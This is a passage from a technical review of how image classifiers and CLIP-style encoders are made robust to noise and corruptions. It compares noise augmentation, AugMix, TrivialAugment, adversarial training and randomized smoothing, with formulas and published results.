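Results were worse for the other types. Under the widest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to just over 80%, still well below the score on clean images. Accuracy on clean images also fell as the share of blurred training images grew. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues write that it "drop[s] around 20%" for the two wider blurs, which could mean a loss of 20 points or a score of 20%. Strong Gaussian noise also lowered clean accuracy when a large share of the training images had it. The paper's general conclusion, that 10% noisy data brings robustness with almost no loss in performance, fits salt-and-pepper noise best.

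They also tested each network only on the type and strength of noise in its own training set. The jump from 25% to 91% therefore shows how well a network can learn one known corruption on small images with ten classes, but not how well it would handle any other corruption.

### Matching the training noise to the test noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the training and test noise levels separately. They again trained small networks on handwritten digits with randomly replaced pixels, drawing new noise every time the program loaded an image. They trained 20 networks at each of 21 noise levels, from no noise to pure noise, and tested at 81 levels.

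At each level of test noise, the most accurate network was one trained with about as much noise as the test images contained. Networks trained on clean digits did worse on noisy digits than those trained with noise, but training with much more noise than the test images contained also lowered accuracy. Every network was still more accurate on cleaner test images.

These experiments corrupted every training image to the same degree, so they show how strong the noise should be but not how many images should have it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on a mix of clean and noisy images gave about 91% accuracy on both. A developer can therefore often train one network on both kinds of image instead of choosing which kind it should handle well.

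For cases where the noise level at test time is unknown, Tahmassebpur and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over all test levels. Training with about 65% of the pixels replaced gave the best average. That figure is a poor default, because the average gives nearly pure noise as much weight as clean images, and very few products receive inputs that noisy. If most users send clean or slightly grainy images, the best training level will be far lower.

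### Weak transfer to other corruptions

The main failure of noise augmentation is that a network can learn to handle one corruption well and gain nothing on another that looks almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by training ResNet-50 on photographs with one distortion at a time. Networks trained and tested on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, beat human observers. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, although people find the two hard to tell apart.

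Yin and colleagues offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones (low frequencies) that carry broad shapes and shading to fine ones (high frequencies) that carry texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their energy in the coarse patterns, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so the noise obscures the fine patterns first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse structure. This helps with other noise and with blur, which also destroys fine detail, but hurts with fog and changes in contrast, which alter the coarse structure. Yin and colleagues found these gains and losses with both Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training.

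Rusak and colleagues had more favourable results in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (2020). Training on Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength matched the best earlier methods on ImageNet-C, although the network had never seen most of the benchmark's corruptions. This is compatible with the frequency account, since three of the 15 corruption types are themselves noise, and average accuracy can rise while accuracy on fog and contrast falls. But the result shows that some of the failures in earlier work came from badly chosen noise strength.

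Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with and without Gaussian noise and tested it on 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. Training with noise raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 73.0% to 83.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 91.7%. Four of the 19 corruptions are types of noise. If those four accounted for the whole gain, accuracy on them would have had to rise by an average of about 49 points. That is possible for a network with no protection. It is more likely that some of the benefit carried over to other types of corruption, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

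### AugMix and other varied alterations

If a network adapts to whatever single alteration it is trained on, an obvious remedy is to alter the images in many ways. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues did this in *AugMix* (2020) and also changed the loss.

AugMix makes an altered copy of a training image in three steps:

1. It copies the image three times and passes each copy through a short random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
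2. It blends the three results into one image, using random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends that image with the original, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the chains,

$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,g_i(x).$$

Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognizable, and blending part of the original back in keeps the label correct. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out every operation that resembled an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes in brightness and contrast, so that models would not train on the kinds of corruption used to test them.

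The loss compares the network's predictions for the original and for two altered copies. Call the three sets of class probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their average $M$. The network minimizes

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Only the prediction for the original image is compared with the label. The part in brackets, called the consistency loss, is zero when all three predictions agree. If a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original but 0.6 and 0.3 on the copies, the average is 0.6 and the consistency loss before weighting is about 0.14. The network can reduce it only by making the three predictions more alike.

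In its developers' tests, AugMix greatly reduced errors on corrupted images without lowering clean accuracy. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) questioned how far that result extends in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They measured the similarity between training alterations and test corruptions by comparing how each changes a network's internal features. The more similar the two were, the better the trained network did. When they tested several recent methods, including AugMix, on new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, the methods' advantage shrank considerably. Leaving out training operations that share a name with a test corruption is therefore not enough to make a test independent, because differently named alterations can have similar effects.

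Even so, varied alterations may help for reasons other than their similarity to the test. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyse a small network trained on artificial data in which each class has two identifying features, much as a photograph of an aircraft may show its nose and its tail. They prove that with ordinary training the network learns to use only one. If an alteration sometimes hides a feature, as cropping or masking does, the network has to learn both, and it can then recognize images that show only one. They also prove that blending images makes the learned features more tolerant of noise. Their proofs do not cover AugMix or real corruptions, but they explain why hiding and blending parts of an image could help with more than one kind of test.

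TrivialAugment, a simpler successor that has since become common, applies one of 14 operations at one of 31 strengths, both chosen at random for each image, and needs no tuning. The next table gives Siedel and colleagues' results for TrivialAugment and two kinds of noise, averaged over five training runs. The patch version adds much stronger noise to only one square region of the image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy over the 19 corruptions. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

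| Alterations in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips only | 93.9% / 73.0% | 73.9% / 45.5% | 58.8% / 22.3% |
| Gaussian noise, whole image | 91.7% / 83.3% | 68.9% / 57.2% | 57.7% / 23.9% |
| Gaussian noise, patch | 94.3% / 81.4% | 73.7% / 55.3% | 58.3% / 23.2% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.4% / 86.8% | 80.4% / 64.0% | 65.4% / 31.7% |
| TrivialAugment and patch noise | 96.3% / 91.0% | 79.6% / 68.8% | 65.6% / 32.2% |
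| TrivialAugment and whole-image noise | 95.5% / 91.0% | 77.3% / 68.1% | 64.9% / 34.9% |

TrivialAugment alone beats either kind of noise alone in every column, on both clean and corrupted images. Adding noise to TrivialAugment raises corrupted accuracy by another four or five points on the two CIFAR datasets, where patch noise reduces clean accuracy less than whole-image noise does. On TinyImageNet, patch noise makes no clear difference, while whole-image noise raises corrupted accuracy by 3.2 points, which is more than the standard deviation between training runs (at most 1.9 points).

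These scores probably overstate the methods' robustness, because some of the alterations used in training are also among the 19 test corruptions, namely Gaussian noise and TrivialAugment's changes in brightness and contrast. Under the benchmark developers' rule, and given Mintun and colleagues' finding about similarity, a fair test would use corruptions unlike any of these. The comparison is still useful to a developer who expects noise similar to the benchmark's.

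### Making a pretrained image encoder more stable

Many developers now start from a pretrained image encoder instead of training a network from scratch. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that later steps use for classification or other tasks. OpenAI trained one such encoder, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding.

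Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that everyday changes to an image alter its embedding and lower classification accuracy. A large version of CLIP classified 68.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly. JPEG compression reduced this by 3.3 points on average, and glass blur by 9.4. They then fine-tuned the encoder (trained it a little further) on 20,000 ImageNet photographs without using the labels.

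Their loss has two parts. Let $f$ be the original encoder, $f'$ the encoder being fine-tuned, and $P(x)$ a compressed copy of image $x$, with the amount of compression drawn anew in each pass through the data. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way. Averaged over the images, the loss is

$$-\cos\big(f'(x),f'(P(x))\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big).$$

The first part trains the new encoder to give an image and its compressed copy similar embeddings, much like the consistency loss in AugMix. The second part keeps the new encoder close to the original on clean images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Liu and colleagues measured stability by the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and its compressed copies. A radius of 0 means that compression has no effect on the embedding, and the largest possible radius is 1.

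| Weight $\lambda$ | Average radius | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

With $\lambda=0$, the encoder is extremely stable but useless, probably because it can keep the first part of the loss low by giving nearly every image the same embedding. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. AugMix avoids this collapse because its loss also includes the label. With $\lambda=1$, clean accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points, but the radius shrinks by about a quarter.

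Liu and colleagues do not report how many compressed images the fine-tuned encoder classifies correctly, so the benefit to users remains unproven. They found that perturbations with a larger average radius reduced the original encoder's accuracy more (a correlation of 0.92 across nine types). But that relationship does not necessarily hold after fine-tuning that targets the radius directly, as the row for $\lambda=0$ shows. The possible gain is also modest, since compression lowered the original encoder's accuracy by only 3.3 points. Fine-tuning at $\lambda=0.5$ lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points, more than half that amount.

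### A medical encoder tuned on clean images

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, made RobustMedCLIP by fine-tuning BioMedCLIP on only clean images. BioMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on 15 million biomedical images with text. The labelled images used for fine-tuning came from five fields: blood cells under the microscope, breast scans, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The main version of RobustMedCLIP used 10% of the available training images.

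The researchers used low-rank adaptation to keep the rest of BioMedCLIP's knowledge intact. This method freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. According to MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), an account by the researchers' university, the training updates about 1% of the parameters and takes less than two hours.

The researchers applied seven corruptions, including motion blur, grain and altered contrast, at five severities to images from each of the five fields. They scored the results by mean corruption error, the ImageNet-C measure, but used the general-purpose CLIP instead of AlexNet as the reference. On blood cell images, MBZUAI reports that BioMedCLIP had an error of 112% and a clean accuracy of 8%, while RobustMedCLIP had an error of 70% and a clean accuracy of 80%.

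The gain in accuracy on clean images largely explains the lower mean corruption error. BioMedCLIP could hardly classify the blood cells even on clean images, and mean corruption error falls when a model becomes more accurate in general. A rough calculation suggests that RobustMedCLIP still did much worse on corrupted images than on clean ones. If BioMedCLIP was also wrong on about 92% of the corrupted images, its score of 112% puts CLIP's own error near 82%. RobustMedCLIP's score of 70% then corresponds to errors on about 57% of corrupted images, compared with 20% of clean ones.

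Imam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the training images rather than their number. The blood-cell figures can't show whether this explanation is right, because ordinary task training could produce the same result. But they do support teaching an encoder the task on clean images before working on noise, if it cannot yet do the task.

### Choosing the strength and the mixture

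When the developer knows what noise to expect, the evidence favours training on a mixture of clean images and images with that type of noise at about the expected strength. Because real noise varies, it makes sense to draw a new strength for each image, as Siedel and colleagues did, up to the worst that users are likely to send. The developer can reasonably start with 10% noisy images and raise that share until accuracy on noisy validation images stops improving, but should check clean accuracy at each step, particularly when training on blur.

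The noise should not be so strong that people can no longer recognize the image. One way to allow stronger alterations is to make the training label less certain as the alteration grows, for example by labeling a heavily obscured image as 70% likely to be a cat. Siedel and colleagues found that these softer labels had little benefit for noise. On CIFAR-10 with whole-image Gaussian noise, accuracy on corrupted images was 83.3% with or without softer labels, and with patch noise it rose by 1.3 points. For random cropping, softer labels raised accuracy on clean images by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5 points.

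When the noise is unknown, varied alterations such as those in TrivialAugment are a better starting point than any single type, and patch noise is a sensible addition. The developer should save some corruptions unlike those used in training for the final test. The developer should also retune the settings for each dataset, because adding patch noise to TrivialAugment gained about five points on CIFAR-100 but made no clear difference on TinyImageNet.

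How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how often users send noisy images. If a method costs $c$ points on clean images and gains $g$ points on noisy ones, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of noisy images is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

On CIFAR-100, adding patch noise to TrivialAugment lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.85 points and raises it on noisy images by 4.82, so overall accuracy improves when more than about 15% of the images are noisy. Whole-image noise without other alterations lowers clean accuracy by 5.02 points and raises noisy accuracy by 11.67, which puts the threshold at about 30%. Both gains are averages over five noise levels, from mild to severe. If users mostly send mildly noisy images, the developer should measure the gain $g$ on such images, because a smaller gain raises the threshold.

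## Adversarial training and smoothing for images

Researchers developed adversarial training and randomized smoothing to protect image models against attackers. Both also affect accuracy on images with ordinary noise, and they usually lower accuracy on clean images. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is avoidable.

### Training against the worst small change

Where noise augmentation minimizes the average loss over random changes, adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst change within a size limit. Madry and colleagues gave the usual formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

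$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the change to image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ for the size limit, or radius. With $p=\infty$, the radius limits the change to each pixel value and is usually written in 255ths, the steps of an 8-bit image. With $p=2$, it limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one.

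Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by projected gradient descent:

1. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit.
2. It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, as in the method of Goodfellow and colleagues.
3. It pulls any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit.
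4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then updates the weights on the altered image with the original label.

With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four steps. Each step needs another pass through the network, which slows training.

TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), separates accuracy from stability:

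$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a consistency loss like AugMix's, except that it uses the most disruptive small change instead of random alterations. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the clean loss is 0.11 and the consistency loss is 0.23. The total is then 0.33 with $\beta=1$ and 1.46 with $\beta=6$. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack from about 49% to 57% and reduced clean accuracy from about 89% to 85%.

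### Smoothing and its certified radius

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. With a base classifier $f$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

In return, the developer gets a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change smaller than a certain straight-line distance can alter the answer. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class at most $p_B$, this certified radius is

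$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, developers set $p_B=1-p_A$, which gives $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.32. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if $p_A$ stayed the same. But more noise makes the base classifier less sure, and if $p_A$ drops to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.26.

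Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), using the same $\sigma$ in training and prediction. They counted the radius as zero for misclassified images, so the approximate clean accuracy in the last column is the average radius over all images divided by the average radius over correctly classified ones.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Average radius, correct images | Average radius, all images | Clean accuracy (calculated) |
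|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | about 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | about 64% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | about 47% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | about 18% |

As $\sigma$ increases, the guarantee for correctly classified images keeps growing, but above $\sigma=0.5$ the average over all images stops rising because the classifier gets so many wrong. Accuracy also falls unevenly across classes, since smoothing can shrink some decision regions more than others. The base classifier needs training on noisy images. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a network without such training at $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy fell to zero on at least eight of the ten classes.

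These certified radii are tiny compared with natural noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.80 corresponds to Gaussian grain with a standard deviation of about 0.014 per value, or less than 4/255, which few viewers would notice. Smoothing may still help with stronger grain because the base classifier was trained on noisy images. But its clean accuracy of 75% at $\sigma=0.25$ is far below the 96% that Siedel and colleagues obtained from TrivialAugment with patch noise, even allowing for different networks.

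### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ordinary noise and attacks are related because both test how close an image is to the region where the model makes mistakes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the relation for a linear classifier. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, where $\mu$ is below one half, the distance to the nearest error is

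$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. So if strong random noise causes even a small error rate, a much smaller, well-chosen change will also cause an error.

Most of the networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction, even though neural networks are not linear. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of $\sigma=0.08$ as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found another error at 0.024, so the formula roughly estimates the distance to one boundary but does not rule out closer errors elsewhere.

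For any classifier, the median distance from an image with Gaussian noise added to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\mu$ is the error rate in that noise (assumed to be below one half), and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A defence that pushes errors far from noisy images must therefore also lower the error rate in that noise, so measuring this error rate is a simple check on a new defence. Several published defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, also showed no improvement in Gaussian noise.

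However, the theorem concerns the surroundings of noisy images, so a network can resist small changes to clean images and still handle noise badly. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes to clean digits, but with 20% pepper noise (random black pixels) it classified 27.5% of digits correctly, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on clean digits. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the network learned, converting pixels to black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but not large ones.

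### Which corruptions improve and which worsen

Adversarial training makes networks more accurate on photographs with noise and several kinds of blur, but less accurate on those with fog or low contrast. Ford and colleagues compared three versions of a network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained version used a radius of 8/255, and the Gaussian version was trained with noise of a newly drawn strength, up to $\sigma=0.1$, for each image. The table shows ten of the 15 corruptions, averaged over five severities.

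| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
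| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 points, improving it on eight of the 15 corruptions and lowering it on the other seven. The losses grew with severity, and in the thickest fog accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 44.2%. This pattern fits the frequency account of Yin and colleagues.

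Results on larger photographs were less encouraging. Rusak and colleagues, in the same work that found benefits from well-tuned Gaussian noise, found that adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, again especially for fog and contrast.

### Why a smaller radius works better

Much of this disagreement comes from the radius, or maximum size, of the changes used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, note that earlier tests used public models whose developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several radii and measured average accuracy over the 15 usual corruptions. Ordinary training gave 74.5%, a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the customary 8/255 gave 73.8%. At 8/255, the network's greater stability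 no longer makes up for the accuracy it loses on all images. The model that best resists attacks is therefore often the wrong choice for natural noise.

The result at 8/255 conflicts with the gain that Ford and colleagues measured at the same radius. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to network type and training settings, since the earlier test used a much wider network. The radius therefore needs to be tuned for each model.

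The best straight-line radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, although typical corruptions move an image at least ten times as far. Kireev and colleagues explain why such small changes help by comparing them with Gaussian noise. In an image with thousands of pixel values, noise of a fixed strength nearly always moves the image about the same distance. With $\sigma=0.05$, nearly every training copy lies about 2.8 from the original, and the network learns nothing about images in between. Its loss was lowest at noise levels near the training strength and higher on cleaner images. Adversarial training searches the whole region inside its radius and did not have this problem. Leaving half of the images clean largely fixed noise augmentation, raising accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%, above that of adversarial training. A direct penalty on the gradient, the term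 in Bishop's analysis, helped much less than either method.

The next table gives accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted ones. ImageNet-100 contains full-size photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes. Layerwise adversarial training also perturbs the network's internal features, so that the attack covers altered images that people see as similar to the original even if many pixels differ.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
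|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% / 74.6% | 86.6% / 47.5% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 93.3% / 82.7% | 86.5% / 47.7% |
| Adversarial, distance limit | 93.6% / 83.4% | 86.3% / 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% / 85.0% | 83.8% / 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0% / 88.6% | 88.4% / 59.3% |
| The same with layerwise adversarial training | 94.8% / 89.6% | 87.1% / 61.1% |

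On ImageNet-100, adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point even with a carefully tuned radius, while AugMix improves it by nearly 12 points and also raises clean accuracy. The Gaussian row looks better than it should because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues also tuned each method on the corruptions they tested, although tuning on the four extra corruptions gave the same results. Accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions fell under every simple method they compared, including adversarial training with a small radius.

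Later tests give little reason to expect that refining adversarial training to resist attacks will help much more with corrupted images. In *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), the best of several adversarial training methods beat the plain version by only 0.57 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The term "adversarial training" can also be misleading. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning on preset levels of blur and grain, which is noise augmentation. Networks trained on one kind of corruption improved on that kind but not the other, and their accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

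### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known case for an unavoidable loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). They constructed a classification problem with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

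With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each weak feature is almost useless on its own, but their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can move the weak features' mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of this size hardly changes it.

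No classifier can do well both with and without this attack. Consider an attacked input from class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct. It looks exactly like a clean input from class $-1$ whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier with high clean accuracy must answer $-1$ for those clean inputs, so it also answers $-1$ for the attacked one. Such attacked inputs are $p/(1-p)=19$ times as common as the clean ones they resemble. If the clean error is $\delta$, accuracy under attack is therefore at most

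$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four or five points. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

The proof is sound, but it applies to photographs only if an allowed attack can make an image of one class look like an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues challenged this premise in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring the distances between images of different classes in four common datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. When classes are more than twice the radius apart, a classifier that picks the class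 of the nearest known image is both accurate and robust on those images. They concluded that the observed loss of accuracy comes from training methods, which produce functions that are not smooth enough or do not generalize well.

That shows that a suitable classifier exists for the images they measured, but not that anyone can learn it. Choosing the class of the nearest training image works poorly on new photographs, because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity in content. Unseen images could also lie closer together than those in the dataset.

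In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) challenged the other premise, that the loss of accuracy would remain with unlimited data. They showed that even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, training on correctly labelled altered copies of examples can raise the error on unaltered inputs if examples are scarce.

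For example, suppose a linear model has three features with true weights 1, 1 and 0, and the only training example is $(1,0,0)$ with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(1,0,0)$. If we add an altered copy, $(0,1,1)$, whose correct target is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both are $(1,0.5,0.5)$. If the second and third features vary independently around zero in new data, with variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+2.25=2.5$. The copy's target was correct, but fitting it put weight on an irrelevant feature that varies widely. More examples would show that the feature is irrelevant and remove the error.

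The remedy they tested, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary model, uses it to label many unlabelled images, and then trains a robust model on all the images. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack compared with adversarial training alone. This supports their view that scarce data causes at least part of the loss, but it doesn't show that enough data would remove all of it. Tsipras and colleagues' example proves that the loss is unavoidable in some problems, while the evidence from images suggests that much of it depends on data and method.

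### What adversarial fine-tuning costs CLIP

In recent results on CLIP, the loss also depends heavily on the method. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of CLIP with five published or new methods at a radius of 1/255. They measured zero-shot accuracy (without training on the test task) on 14 datasets, including pets, food, cars and satellite images. Accuracy under attack is the average over three kinds of attack.

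| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 2.4% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 38.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 25.4% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.0% |

TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked ImageNet images with their class names, and PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR add terms that keep the encoder closer to the original CLIP. FARE doesn't use labels. It finds the change to an image that moves its embedding furthest, then trains the encoder to bring the embedding back. This preserves more of what CLIP learned in its original training but gives the least protection against attacks. AdvFLYP trains on a million images and captions from the web, as CLIP's original training did. It is much more robust than FARE but keeps less accuracy on unattacked images.

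FARE's average loss of 2.6 points varies across datasets. Accuracy did not fall on pets or on one set of everyday objects, but it dropped from 38.3% to 28.7% on satellite images. Testing only on images like those used for fine-tuning can miss such losses. PMG-AFT scored higher than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images (61.7% against 59.8%), the kind it had trained on, but accuracy fell from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs.

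Part of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning itself. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller and narrower training set, and included a model fine-tuned only on clean images. On the 13 test datasets that the two comparisons share, the original CLIP averages 65.6%, the model fine-tuned on clean images 53.7%, and TeCoA 42.6%. Roughly half of TeCoA's loss appears without any adversarial images, though this estimate is rough because the two groups' test procedures may differ. FARE, trained on the same small dataset, averages 60.2%, so adversarial fine-tuning can damage CLIP less than careless clean fine-tuning.

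Testing a defence against attacks may not show whether it helps with natural noise. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from images step by step and tracked how CLIP's embeddings changed. The embeddings of clean and slightly grainy images changed gradually, while those of attacked images changed abruptly. Their defence uses this difference to find attacked images and repair them before classification, without retraining CLIP. It is meant to leave grainy images unchanged, so it offers no obvious help with grain.

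### When to use these methods for natural noise

If nobody is likely to attack the model, varied augmentation with a consistency loss is the better first choice. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, this combination beat adversarial training on clean and corrupted images, for both small and large photographs. Adversarial training is worth trying as an addition, with a small radius tuned on corrupted validation images. It is most promising when the developer expects blur or grain but doesn't know exactly which kind. It is a poor choice for a camera that will often face fog or low contrast.

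On CIFAR-10, adding the layerwise version to AugMix lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on clean images and raised it by 1.0 on corrupted ones. By the break-even formula from the previous section, the addition therefore reduces total errors if more than about 17% of images are corrupted. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on clean images and rose by 1.8 on corrupted ones, which raises the threshold to about 42%. The layerwise version also took longer to train on ImageNet-100, at 6.2 hours compared with 3.9 for ordinary training.

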